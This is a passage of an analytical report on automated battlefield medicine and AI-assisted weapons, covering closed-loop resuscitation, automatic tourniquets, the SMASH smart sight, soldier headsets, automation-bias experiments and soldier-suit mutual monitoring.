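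In a hospital, 20 healthy volunteers held their breath to set off the injector. It did not reliably pierce the skin of the first two, so the researchers moved it to firmer, flatter skin. It then injected the other 18, on average 19 seconds after they stopped breathing. Three of them needed two to six attempts because they moved involuntarily. The study shows that the parts work together, but it did not test the complete device on a real overdose.

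The software treats any large movement as a sign that the person is probably not overdosing, which is reasonable for someone alone in a room. On a battlefield, comrades drag the wounded and vehicles shake them, so under the same rule the software could withhold an injection from a soldier who had stopped breathing.

Chan and colleagues' injector also gives only one dose, even if breathing doesn't restart. *An autonomous implantable device for the prevention of death from opioid overdose* describes a later implant that partly addresses this limitation by alerting emergency responders when it releases the drug.

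### Blood and fluids in a helicopter

ReFit is part of the TRACIR (Trauma Care in a Rucksack) project. In 2019 the US Department of Defense gave the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University four-year contracts worth more than $7.2 million for the project (Carnegie Mellon University's *Pitt, CMU Receive Department of Defense Contracts*, 2019). The Robot Report's *Carnegie Mellon, Pitt to create autonomous robotic trauma care system* (2019) described the goal as a "hard and soft robotic suit". Artur Dubrawski, who led Carnegie Mellon's work, imagined a backpack that would open by itself, crawl onto a wounded soldier and start treatment (Carnegie Mellon University's *Autonomous Trauma Care Extends ‘Golden Hour’ for Saving Lives*).

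Pinsky and colleagues tested a much less mobile system. They anaesthetised 15 pigs, placed catheters in their blood vessels and cut their livers. ReFit treated 12 of them, including four that travelled by helicopter or by ambulance and helicopter. All 12 were alive and stable three hours after the injury. Two of the three untreated pigs died within an hour.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit of the software. Surgeons packed the liver wounds of the 12 treated pigs and closed their abdomens, but did neither for the other three, so the packing may have saved some of the animals. A better comparison is with a senior critical-care physician in the team's earlier work, who stabilised pigs about as quickly as ReFit did. *Performance of closed-loop resuscitation of haemorrhagic shock* reports that, in rats, a closed-loop device kept blood pressure in the target range for about the same share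 of the time as a physician did.

One failure that matters a great deal for a suit began when a cable between the pressure monitor and the computer came loose as the team moved a pig out of the ambulance. The software froze, and the pump kept delivering norepinephrine at the last rate. Because the device had no alarm, the team took 10 minutes to discover the fault. Restarting the system took another 15 minutes, and by then the pig's blood pressure was above the target.

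Auto-GCAS could respond to a fault by doing nothing, but a device in the middle of an infusion has no neutral option, because continuing may raise blood pressure too far and stopping suddenly may let it collapse. An alarm would help only if someone was close enough to respond.

### Tourniquets that tighten themselves

The US Army Institute of Surgical Research has built an inflatable tourniquet that looks for the small spikes in cuff pressure that an arterial pulse causes. Winter, Bedolla and colleagues (2026), in *Automated pneumatic tourniquet for hemorrhage control evaluated using an adaptive testing platform*, give the rule for the fastest version:

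increase in pressure = (pulses in 5 seconds / 6) × 0.5 × (360 − current pressure)

The cuff tightens in steps until the software finds no pulse. At 200 mmHg, it adds 80 mmHg if the software finds six pulses and 40 mmHg if it finds three.

This automatic version took an average of 39 seconds to stop water flowing through a silicone limb. An experienced person with a hand-inflated cuff took 16 seconds, although the difference was not statistically significant in so few runs. The machine did better at maintaining the tourniquet. When the researchers made the limb shrink so that the cuff slipped, the limb lost 12 millilitres of fluid with the automatic version and 36 with the hand-inflated one. The researchers suggest that a person could tighten the cuff and leave the machine to maintain the pressure.

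The software sometimes classified blood flow as stopped when it was not. It also counts any pulse as bleeding, so it would cut off the blood supply to a healthy arm. This is harmless while a person decides where the tourniquet goes, but a suit with a cuff in every sleeve and trouser leg would need another way to tell whether a limb was wounded.

Bleeding at the groin or shoulder is harder to stop because an ordinary tourniquet does not fit there. *Smart, automated junctional tourniquets leveraging AI-driven ultrasound guidance* (Hernandez Torres, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes two prototypes in which AI reads an ultrasound image, guides the user to the right place and controls a motor that presses on the artery. The prototypes stopped the flow in a model groin in about 20 seconds. The software that judges whether the artery is closed was right on 98.7 percent of stored images, but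 on only about 83 percent when the prototypes were running.

### Military projects in 2025 and 2026

Field trials so far have tested machines that find and assess the wounded. In May 2026, US Army medics in Poland tried sensors from six companies, designed to detect internal bleeding and other hidden danger signs (Hepburn, in *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army's Innovation Engine*). The medics still decided on the treatment. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) likewise leaves the final decision to a person, after software has used a drone's view of the casualties to sort them by severity.

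The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its Triage Challenge in November 2026. The winning team, RoboScout, used drones and robot dogs to locate casualties, measure their pulse and breathing from a distance, and mark them on medics' tablets (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*). Medics working with the robots found every casualty the organisers had placed, while those without found about half. But the team steered the robots by hand for nearly 40 percent of each run, according to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026). The programme manager said the teams' models still needed checking against data from real trauma patients (UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*).

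DARPA's *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage* (MASH) sets out a more ambitious plan for treatment, a $32.4 million programme for robots that find and stop bleeding inside the torso. The software must locate the bleed, decide whether to treat it and choose the treatment, while the medic positions the robot and changes its tools. The programme excludes research on human subjects and ends before any application for medical approval.

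In May 2026 the agency also asked small companies to propose robots that could inject drugs or link together into a "smart tourniquet" (Military Times' *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (2026)). The companies can first demonstrate the robots in a laboratory or on a manikin.

| System | Who or what decides to treat | Who or what delivers treatment | Stage at the end of 2026 |
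|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma sensors in Poland | Medic | Medic | Tried in a military exercise |
| RoboScout | Medic | Medic | Tried on actors and manikins |
| Army automatic tourniquet | Person who puts it on | Machine | Tried on a silicone limb |
| ReFit | Software | Pumps | Tried on pigs |
| Naloxone injector | Software | Injector | Tried on volunteers holding their breath |
| MASH | Software | Robot, with a medic's help | In development |

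### Why most automatic treatments could be mistakes

Dangerous bleeding, like a tripwire on a patrol, is rare enough for false alarms to outnumber real ones. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 10 soldiers out of 1,000 bleed dangerously. The suit detects 95 percent of dangerous bleeds (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 98 percent of the other soldiers (its specificity). On average it would treat 9.5 of the 10 who need it and 19.8 of the 990 who do not:

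share of treatments that are right = 9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8) = 32 percent

The device would give about 29 treatments, with about two wrong ones for every right one. It would do more good than harm only if a wrong treatment did less than half the harm that a right one prevented.

The example assumes the suit makes one decision per soldier, but a suit would keep checking. If it made ten independent decisions about each soldier, with the same error rate each time, it would wrongly treat about 181 of the 990 at least once.

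Restricting the suit to soldiers with a known wound would help greatly. About 10 percent of casualties with limb injuries in Ukraine bleed massively, according to *Early Anti-Rhabdomyolysis Infusion Therapy Before Tourniquet Release*. Among 1,000 such casualties, the same device would treat 95 correctly and 18 wrongly, so 84 percent of its treatments would be correct. To do as well among all soldiers, it would need a specificity of about 99.8 percent. The 84 percent is probably optimistic, though, because a badly wounded soldier is harder to distinguish from a lightly wounded one than from an unhurt one.

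People also apply many tourniquets unnecessarily. *TCCC Quick-Look*, a set of training slides on combat care, reports studies in which 40 to 75 percent of tourniquets applied before hospital were medically unnecessary (Butler, Holcomb and Dorlac, 2026). A device that was wrong two-thirds of the time would fall within that range. But people mostly put unnecessary tourniquets on soldiers who are already wounded, whereas the suit in the example would often disable someone who was unhurt and still fighting.

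### What a wrong treatment costs

The harm from an unnecessary tourniquet depends heavily on how soon the soldier reaches a surgeon. Butler and colleagues write that tourniquets have not caused complications when evacuation takes less than two hours. *Misuse of tourniquets in Ukraine may be costing more lives and limbs* (2024) reports that evacuation there often takes more than six hours. Unnecessary tourniquets in Ukraine have led to amputations, kidney damage and deaths. One soldier in Butler and colleagues' slides had only a minor fragment wound in his forearm, but surgeons had to amputate the arm after it had been under a tourniquet for 11.5 hours.

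Long tourniquet use does not usually lead to amputation. Samarskiy, Khoroshun and Vorokhta report amputations in 3.7 percent of cases in a Ukrainian series with an average tourniquet time of 206 minutes. But a tight cuff is very painful, and a soldier with a numb leg cannot run for cover, so his comrades may have to carry him under fire.

A misplaced tourniquet can also hide the real emergency. *Life Over Limb* (Patterson, Bryan and colleagues, 2024) describes seven Ukrainian casualties who all arrived with tourniquets. Six had superficial limb wounds. The seventh had blood pooling on his trousers and a tourniquet on his leg, but the wound was in his lower chest, and he died. A suit that relied on a wet trouser leg to detect bleeding could make the same mistake.

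Patterson and colleagues also found that medical records often omit when a tourniquet went on. A suit that doesn't treat anyone could still record the time and remind a medic to check the limb.

The harm from a wrong injection depends on the drug. If a wounded soldier had received fentanyl for pain, naloxone would bring the pain back. A strong painkiller such as ketamine can leave a soldier confused while holding a loaded rifle, so combat-care guidelines warn medics that they may need to disarm a casualty after giving it, which a suit cannot do.

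### Consent, refusal and the mission

Doctors normally need a patient's consent. In an emergency, doctors may, under medical ethics, treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that he would want to live, unless they know that he has refused treatment. This exception covers only treatment that cannot wait. It could justify a suit stopping severe bleeding, but not giving a drug that a medic could give an hour later.

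According to TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, Jeremy Pamplin, who runs the Triage Challenge, points out that trauma patients cannot consent in advance. Soldiers are a partial exception, because an army knows who may be wounded and can ask them before they deploy.

A conscious soldier can answer when treatment is needed. Chan and colleagues suggest that a phone could prompt the wearer and allow the injection only if there is no response. A suit could do the same before tightening a tourniquet. A ten-second delay would add little risk even with a severed artery, which usually takes minutes to kill.

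The case is harder when a soldier refuses treatment. A competent adult may ordinarily refuse even life-saving treatment, and a soldier might have a good reason to, such as needing both hands to climb out of a burning vehicle. But blood loss causes confusion, so his refusal may not reflect what he would want with a clear head. A medic can talk to him and judge whether he is thinking clearly. A suit that ignored refusals whenever the heart rate was high would override frightened soldiers as well as confused ones. It would be safer for the suit to accept the refusal and alert a medic, even though some confused soldiers would go untreated for longer.

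US Army policy gives soldiers less freedom than civilians to refuse medical care, and usually requires them to accept care needed to save their lives. Commanders apply that policy with medical advice, so the policy alone does not justify leaving the decision to software.

Treatment can also serve the mission at the patient's expense. ReFit's operator can set the target blood pressure to any level. Until a medic has controlled the bleeding, treatment usually keeps the pressure fairly low, because raising it can restart the bleeding. A commander who needed a wounded radio operator awake for another ten minutes might prefer a higher target than a surgeon would. The World Medical Association holds that medical ethics in war is the same as in peace, which would rule out the higher target unless it also served the patient. An army should let medical staff set such targets and keep a record of every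 change.

### Triage by algorithm

When there are more casualties than medics can treat, someone has to decide whom to treat first. DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether software could make such choices as a trusted person would. The agency chose situations with no agreed right answer, so developers cannot just train software on correct decisions (DARPA (2022)).

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured four tendencies in human decision-makers: favouring patients who were not to blame for the situation, favouring their own unit, protecting themselves, and searching for more casualties instead of staying with current ones. They then adjusted AI systems to match particular people. Kitware, one of the contractors, explains in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that a language model scores each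 option against these tendencies and a separate statistical step makes the choice.

Sixty-four military medical staff rated the results. They trusted an AI more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was weak (r of about 0.22). Resemblance accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to one of two systems, they chose the matched AI over the unadjusted one 85 percent of the time.

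These results concern medics' trust, and a medic can trust a system that shares his faults. An AI that matched a medic who favoured his own unit would favour it too. That could break the law, because the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated. The AI would also be acting on the medic's preferences, although the patients bear the consequences and nobody has asked them.

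The programme planned to move from small units to mass casualties (DARPA, 2023), but Kitware reports that its second phase turned to cybersecurity instead.

### Rules for devices and unapproved products

The main American guidance on closed-loop treatment is FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It covers devices that use feedback from the body to adjust treatment automatically, such as insulin pumps and systems that control blood pressure. This describes ReFit well, but it describes Chan and colleagues' injector less clearly, because the injector gives one dose and makes no adjustments afterwards.

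The guidance recommends how manufacturers should design and test these devices, but it does not bind them. It lists automation bias, the tendency to believe a machine without checking, among the hazards. It gives no specific advice on machine learning and recommends that manufacturers discuss such designs with FDA. FDA lists the guidance as final, and an added note refers manufacturers to the quality-management rules that took effect in February 2026.

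Separate laws apply when the military gives troops unapproved medical products. As the statutes stood in 2025, section 1107 of Title 10 of the US Code requires the Defense Department to notify service members when it asks or orders them to take an experimental drug, or a drug for an unapproved use. Only the President can waive their consent for a particular military operation, and must first find in writing that obtaining it would not be in the interests of national security. Section 1107a gives the President a similar power over products, including devices, that the FDA has authorised for emergency use. In 2004 a federal court halted compulsory anthrax vaccination partly because no President had waived consent.

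Emergency authorisation is a realistic route for battlefield treatments, and the FDA used it in 2018 to let the US military give a French freeze-dried plasma to bleeding casualties. An automatic tourniquet could be authorised the same way, but section 1107 itself covers only drugs, so an army that wanted to try an experimental tourniquet on soldiers would have to follow the rules for research on human subjects. Those rules normally require consent in advance and allow only narrow exceptions for emergencies.

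## Who decides to aim and fire when a machine advises or blocks?

Some infantry rifles already have software that holds back a shot after the soldier has pulled the trigger. The soldier still picks the target and can switch the function off, so he keeps more control than the word "block" suggests. Headsets that mark threats and recommend actions have no effect on the trigger, and in late 2026 the US Army was still testing prototypes of them. But they could influence who gets shot more than the rifle software does, because a soldier with two seconds to act will probably look only where the display directs him.

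### Headsets on trial

The US Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command programme pays three companies to develop a display that foot soldiers wear in front of their eyes. According to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026), the Army wants the display to combine night vision, AI, graphics laid over the real scene, and links to systems such as drones. The programme replaced the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a headset that Microsoft first developed. Soldiers who tested the headset complained that it was heavy and made them nauseous. The Army dropped the project, which could have been worth up to $22 billion.

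Rivet and Anduril announced their agreements in September 2025 (Simkins, 2025, *Here's what's new in soldier gear in 2025 and beyond*). Elbit Systems of America followed in March 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *Soldier Borne Mission Command system to be developed for U.S. Army*).

| Company | Agreement | Design | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivet | $195 million | Smart glasses | The company says it has delivered its first 70 prototypes |
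| Anduril | $159 million | Glasses with a fold-down night sensor, now under redesign | Army Rangers have tried company-owned sets; 170 prototypes of the new design are due |
| Elbit America | $120.5 million | Head-worn display that shares threat data between soldiers | In development |

An Anduril executive told reporters in August 2026 that the company had "already delivered" its first headsets, which the 75th Ranger Regiment had just tried in Seattle. Anduril then clarified that it still owned those headsets and would formally deliver a redesigned version. Testing of the new design should begin in early 2027, and the Army may not choose a version to produce until fiscal 2028. Anduril was also waiting for permission to release the Rangers' comments, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the headset improved their decisions. War on the Rocks' *Tracing the Future Soldier's Tech Stack* (2026)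 lists the programme among technologies still to come and calls what soldiers already have "relatively modest".

The companies describe much larger ambitions. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, introduced its EagleEye headset as "a new teammate" for soldiers, according to Army Technology. *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Rivet's chief executive imagines a soldier commanding an AI agent that commands robots and drones. Neither statement describes anything soldiers have used in combat.

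The wearer controls how much advice appears. On Anduril's prototype, a short press of a button brings up quick information, a long press shows more detail, and letting go clears the view. In daylight, the soldier then sees the street through ordinary glasses. The redesigned version uses digital night vision, which shows him a camera picture on screens close to his eyes. If he cleared the graphics at night, he would still see an image produced by the machine, and he would have to take the headset off to check it against his own view.

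### How a sight holds back a shot

SMASH, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, is a computerised sight that fits on a standard rifle. It works as a plain red-dot sight until the soldier turns on its fire control, according to BGR's *US Marines Are Using This New Anti-Drone Smart Scope*. Centrum.cz's *Izraelská AI převzala kontrolu nad spouští vojenské zbraně*, a Czech news article, describes what happens next when the target is a drone:

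1. The soldier points the rifle at the drone and presses a small button to lock on to it.
2. He pulls the trigger and holds it, but the rifle does not fire.
3. The display shows a moving point, which allows for the drone's speed and direction, and he steers the crosshair towards it.
4. When the crosshair and the point line up, the software releases the shot.

While this mode is on, the rifle fires only if the soldier pulls the trigger and the software allows the shot.

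| Decision | Soldier | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Searches the scene | Can point out possible targets |
| Choosing the target | Locks on | Follows the target he chose |
| Aiming | Moves the rifle | Calculates where it should point |
| Firing | Holds the trigger | Picks the moment |
| Cancelling | Lets go of the trigger or turns the mode off | Holds fire while it predicts a miss |

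A rifle fitted with SMASH fires only while the soldier holds the trigger, so letting go presumably cancels the shot. With an ordinary rifle, he judges the scene and chooses when to fire, but with SMASH he permits a shot for as long as he holds the trigger and does not know exactly when it will come. If a comrade ran into the line of fire and the software released the shot a quarter of a second later, a soldier with the 280-millisecond reaction time that Kasahara and colleagues assumed could not let go in time. The soldier has to keep watching the whole scene while the display draws his attention to one moving point.

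The software predicts whether the bullet will hit the target the soldier locked on to. Nothing in the maker's description suggests that it also judges whether he should shoot at that target. In *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones* (Schogol, 2026), Scott Thompson, who runs Smart Shooter's American operations, said the user identifies the target "independently or using the detection system guidance". The sight works against targets on the ground as well as in the air. It may spare bystanders by preventing stray rounds, but if a soldier locks on to the wrong person, it makes him more likely to kill that person.

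SMASH overrides the soldier for an instant, but it does so to help him hit a target, which is why he turned the mode on. He can also turn it off and fire at will, according to SlashGear's *These High-Tech 'Smart Scopes' Could Be America's Best Answer To Enemy Drones*. A suit that locked its wearer's legs and had no off switch would control him much more.

### Who uses SMASH, and how well it works

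The US Army signed a $10.7 million contract in 2026 for the latest model of the SMASH sight, with delivery due between July and September. A Pentagon task force had ordered just over 200 of the sights in March for $6.1 million, or roughly $30,000 each if the price covered nothing else. Photographs from April 2026 show US Marines training with SMASH on their way to the Middle East, according to *Прицел с интеллектом*, a report by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI. The report also lists Israel, Britain, Germany and Australia as users, although the Australian contract it describes is for an evaluation. The Israeli military approved the sight after trying it with infantry and special forces, according to StrategyPage's *AI Gun Sights* (2026).

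These purchases show that armies think the sight is useful, but public evidence of its accuracy is poor. Centrum.cz reports that soldiers shooting at a weaving drone about 100 metres away have at most a 5 percent chance of a hit, and that SMASH raises the chance of a first-shot hit to more than 80 percent. The article names no trial behind either figure. It also says the software fires only when a hit is 100 percent certain, which does not fit a success rate of 80 percent.

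Even taken at face value, the comparison depends on what the 5 percent refers to. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in six seconds. In that time a soldier could fire perhaps 12 aimed shots. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of hitting, his chance of at least one hit would be:

1 − 0.95¹² = 46 percent

One assisted shot with an 80 percent chance of hitting would be better, but only if the software released it in time. If it released a single shot in fewer than about 58 percent of attacks (0.46 / 0.80), the soldier would do better without it. But if the 5 percent is the chance of a hit from a whole magazine, the software would need to release a shot in only about 6 percent of attacks to match unassisted fire. A useful trial would therefore report how often the software failed to release a shot before the drone arrived, as well as how often the shots hit.

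### Is blocking a shot safer than starting one?

A machine that can only block shots seems safer than one that can fire by itself, because a mistaken shot may kill someone at once, whereas a soldier can often try again after a mistaken block. Requiring the machine's permission as well as the soldier's also cannot add wrong shots, provided that the soldier behaves as before. But a soldier who trusts software to filter out bad shots could pull the trigger sooner, much as a pilot who trusts an automatic recovery system could fly lower.

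The second permission also stops some shots that the soldier needs. SMASH's test suits drones, because a miss achieves nothing, but it would suit a firefight badly, because soldiers often shoot near an enemy to keep him behind cover while others move. A rule that allows only likely hits would block that fire. The off switch solves this if the soldier has time to use it, but someone who is tracking a drone when an attacker comes round a corner may not.

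Suppose a future sight went further and blocked shots at people its software classified as civilians. The rule for takeovers, p > W/(W + H), can also apply here. H is now the harm of shooting a civilian, W is the harm of leaving a soldier undefended, and p is the probability that the target is a civilian. If both harms count equally, the software should block only when p is above 50 percent. An army that expects its soldiers to accept extra danger to protect civilians would give H more weight, and if H were three times W, the threshold would fall to 25 percent. Software that recognised civilians poorly could still do more harm than good at either threshold.

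Whether a machine's block would prevent a mistaken shot depends on whether the machine has identified the target correctly. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A block based on it would have saved the passengers. In 2003 errors in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, according to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. The same kind of block would not have helped in those accidents, because the machine's identification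 was wrong.

Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. This bias may also lead people to favour blocking. An inquiry would probably follow if a machine released a shot that killed a civilian, but investigators might attribute a soldier's death to the enemy even if the machine had stopped the soldier from firing. Armies could correct for this by having the sight record every trigger pull and delay, and counting the shots it blocked as well as those it released.

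### How people use advice about targets

Automation bias, or believing a machine too readily, takes two forms. In an error of commission, a soldier acts on bad advice, for example by shooting at a farmer the headset has marked as hostile. In an error of omission, he fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example when he walks past an unmarked window with a rifleman behind it. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine, as the Vincennes crew arguably did.

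Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this question that used a military task. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, and taught them to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the algorithm or analyst as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing. The recommendations were correct or incorrect at random.

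People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn's model predicts a rate of 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. They interpret this as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to trust AI but too little to recognise its limits. If they are right, a short introductory course on a new headset might make soldiers rely on it too much.

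Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, however, because the advice was often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so it was reasonable for them to take advice. Those with perfect practice scores changed their answers 18 percent of the time when AI advised them, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong.

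Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of rounds with advice and the civilians in 23 percent. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the civilians barely responded to this information. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to the cadets. The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and suggest that military education may be one reason.

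Skill is at least as good an explanation. The cadets got 77 percent of their practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the civilians, and the earlier experiment had already found that people who do well in practice take less advice. The groups also differed in other ways. All the cadets attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director invited completed the survey. Still, it is encouraging that the cadets paid attention to how well their adviser had been tested. An army could use this by telling soldiers how often a headset is wrong, and in what conditions.

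Neither experiment put anyone in danger, and every participant made a first judgement before seeing the advice. A headset would usually show its marker before the soldier had made a judgement. He might then never form his own opinion, so these experiments could underestimate how much he would rely on the marker.

More accurate advice does not remove the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose one headset misidentifies 10 people in every 100 and soldiers act on 30 percent of those mistakes, so three get through. A better headset misidentifies only 2 in 100, but soldiers have come to trust it and act on 90 percent of its mistakes, so 1.8 get through. The better headset is still safer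 because it makes fewer mistakes, but its wearer catches only one in ten of them, so an army that relied on him to catch the rest would be overestimating that safeguard. The paper warns that even knowledgeable users can make obvious errors in this way, and recommends changes to training, design and organisational processes.

### What soldiers want from armed machines

*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) summarises answers to four questionnaires from more than 130 soldiers, most of them American. Researchers at the US Army's Armaments Center collected the answers between December 2023 and September 2024, often after field exercises. The questions concerned autonomous weapons and battlefield robots, so the answers apply only indirectly to sights and headsets.

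Some soldiers would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, others would accept one if a person supervised it or pulled the trigger, and a few would let AI identify and attack targets by itself. They were generally more comfortable with AI that finds and watches targets than with AI that attacks them. They wanted to control a weapon at every stage, and especially to be able to stop it in an emergency. SMASH fits most of these preferences fairly well, since the soldier pulls the trigger and can cancel.

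Soldiers expected AI weapons to make them more effective and reduce their workload, but they did not see them as teammates or "battle buddies". This does not fit well with the marketing of headsets, since Luckey has a similar role in mind for EagleEye. Soldiers also wanted to know how a system tells friend from foe, how often it has failed on similar missions, and what independent testers found. No public test of the new headsets has yet provided this information.

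The soldiers' standards for accuracy appear inconsistent. In written answers, they asked for at least 90 percent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 percent for civilians and friendly troops. When asked how confident an AI would have to be before they acted, their answers averaged 70 to 80 percent. If an AI's confidence matched its real accuracy, identifications made with 75 percent confidence would be wrong one time in four. Part of the gap may arise because the confidence questions covered several stages of an attack, and it is reasonable to act on weaker evidence when following a target than when firing at it. Only 22 soldiers answered one confidence questionnaire and 10 the other, and Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution about the figures.

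### When advice settles the outcome

A headset can determine what a soldier does without blocking anything. Suppose he enters a street with 12 windows and has two seconds before he must move. If each window takes half a second to check, he can check four. If the headset marks three as suspicious, he will probably check those and one more, leaving eight unchecked. He was free to look at any of the windows, but the headset's marks largely determined which ones he checked. If a rifleman is behind one of the other eight, the soldier's good judgement won't help him.

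This might still be better than searching unaided, when he would also miss eight windows and pick his four with less information. The headset helps if its markers are better than his own guesses. It does harm if the software was trained on streets that look different, or if the enemy has worked out what it fails to mark. The soldier is unlikely to notice either problem during the patrol, because he learns nothing about the windows he didn't check.

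Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an opinion essay, argues that a system which controls the number and variety of options can steer people towards choices they would not have made on their own, often without their noticing. It adds that human oversight may be an illusion when the person relies on the same inputs as the machine. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly describes AI taking over sensing, targeting and parts of judgement while people keep the higher-level choices. Both essays concern military AI in general, and neither reports an experiment with soldiers.

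Headquarters have moved further in this direction than the infantry. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven targeting system, matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. If both groups processed a similar number of targets, each person in the smaller group would have about a hundredth of the time to examine each one. They may have full authority to reject the system's suggestions but little time to work out which ones they should reject.

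The same thing could happen to a soldier on foot through a chain of small steps. His headset marks a figure on a roof, he turns towards it, his sight highlights the same figure, and he locks on and holds the trigger. The software then picks the moment to fire. He has approved every step, and nothing has overridden him. But if the headset and the sight use the same threat data, the second marker may feel like confirmation but is not independent evidence. Engineers could reduce this risk by showing where each marker came from, or by making the sight identify targets only from its own camera.

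Rivet's plan for AI agents would add an intermediary between the soldier and the drones. A soldier commanding several drones through an agent would see the parts of the battlefield that the agent reported and choose among the actions it proposed. He could refuse every proposal, but to judge whether refusing was wise, he would need information from outside the agent, such as a direct view of the street or a radio call from someone who had one.

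## Can soldier and machine protect each other from mistakes?

Soldiers routinely catch each other's mistakes. One sees that another is swaying in the heat, or reminds him that he has left a radio behind. A suit and its wearer could protect each other too, but only from some mistakes. Sensors can estimate whether a soldier is overheating, but they can't establish whether he is making a bad decision. The soldier can notice a low battery, but a motor can finish a wrong movement before he can react. Designers therefore have to limit the harm from fast mistakes in advance.

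The evidence comes from human teams, civilian workers, athletes, an industrial exoskeleton and bomb-disposal robots. None of it tests whether a soldier and a suit can protect each other from mistakes.

### How people in teams back each other up

*Is there a “Big Five” in Teamwork?* (Salas, Sims and Burke, 2005) reviewed 20 years of research and identified five components of good teamwork. One is mutual performance monitoring, which means keeping track of teammates' work while doing one's own, to catch slips early. Another is backup behaviour, which means helping a teammate who needs it by giving advice, assisting with the task or completing it for them. A machine can similarly advise, assist or take over.

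Monitoring works only if teammates have a similar understanding of the task. Someone who doesn't know what a colleague is meant to be doing can't tell a mistake from a change of plan. A suit will often lack this information. If a soldier leaves the road because of an order he heard a minute ago, the sensors register the same movements as they would if he were lost.

People also need to trust each other, or they see monitoring as surveillance and resent it. Salas and colleagues cite research suggesting that teams may do worse when members respond to unnecessary requests for help, because other work goes undone. Unneeded help from a suit does more direct harm, since it moves the soldier's body.

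Two monitors are better than one only if the second keeps looking:

chance that both miss = chance the machine misses × chance the soldier misses what the machine missed

Suppose a soldier working alone misses 10 tripwires in 100 and a sensor misses 20. If their misses are unrelated, only 2 in 100 get past both. But if the soldier relies on the sensor so heavily that he overlooks 60 percent of the tripwires it fails to flag, 12 get past both, which is 2 more than he would have missed alone.

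### What a suit can measure about its wearer

Heat strain is the most promising case. The usual way to measure a moving person's core temperature is a sensor in a swallowed capsule, which is awkward to issue to a whole company every day. An alternative is the Estimated Core Temperature algorithm, which de Korte, Veenstra and colleagues (2022), in *A Heart Rate Based Algorithm to Estimate Core Temperature Responses*, tested on elite athletes in hot, humid conditions. It predicts temperature from a series of heart rates. In simplified form, an estimate of this type works as follows:

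new estimate = old estimate + k × (measured heart rate − heart rate expected at the old estimate)

The factor k is small because heart rate changes much faster than body temperature. If k is 0.001 °C per beat and the heart is beating 20 times a minute faster than expected, the estimate rises by 0.02 °C at that update. With one update a minute, a short sprint barely changes the estimate, but an hour of hard marching raises it noticeably.

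The clearest error figures come from civilians. *Validation of the ECTemp™ algorithm in construction workers* compared the algorithm's estimates of core temperature with readings from swallowed capsules in 102 people during a summer shift. With a chest strap, the estimates were 0.16 °C too low on average, with a spread of 0.30 °C. With a smartwatch, which 60 of the workers wore, they were 0.09 °C too low, with a spread of 0.28 °C. The researchers judged both versions adequate for monitoring a group.

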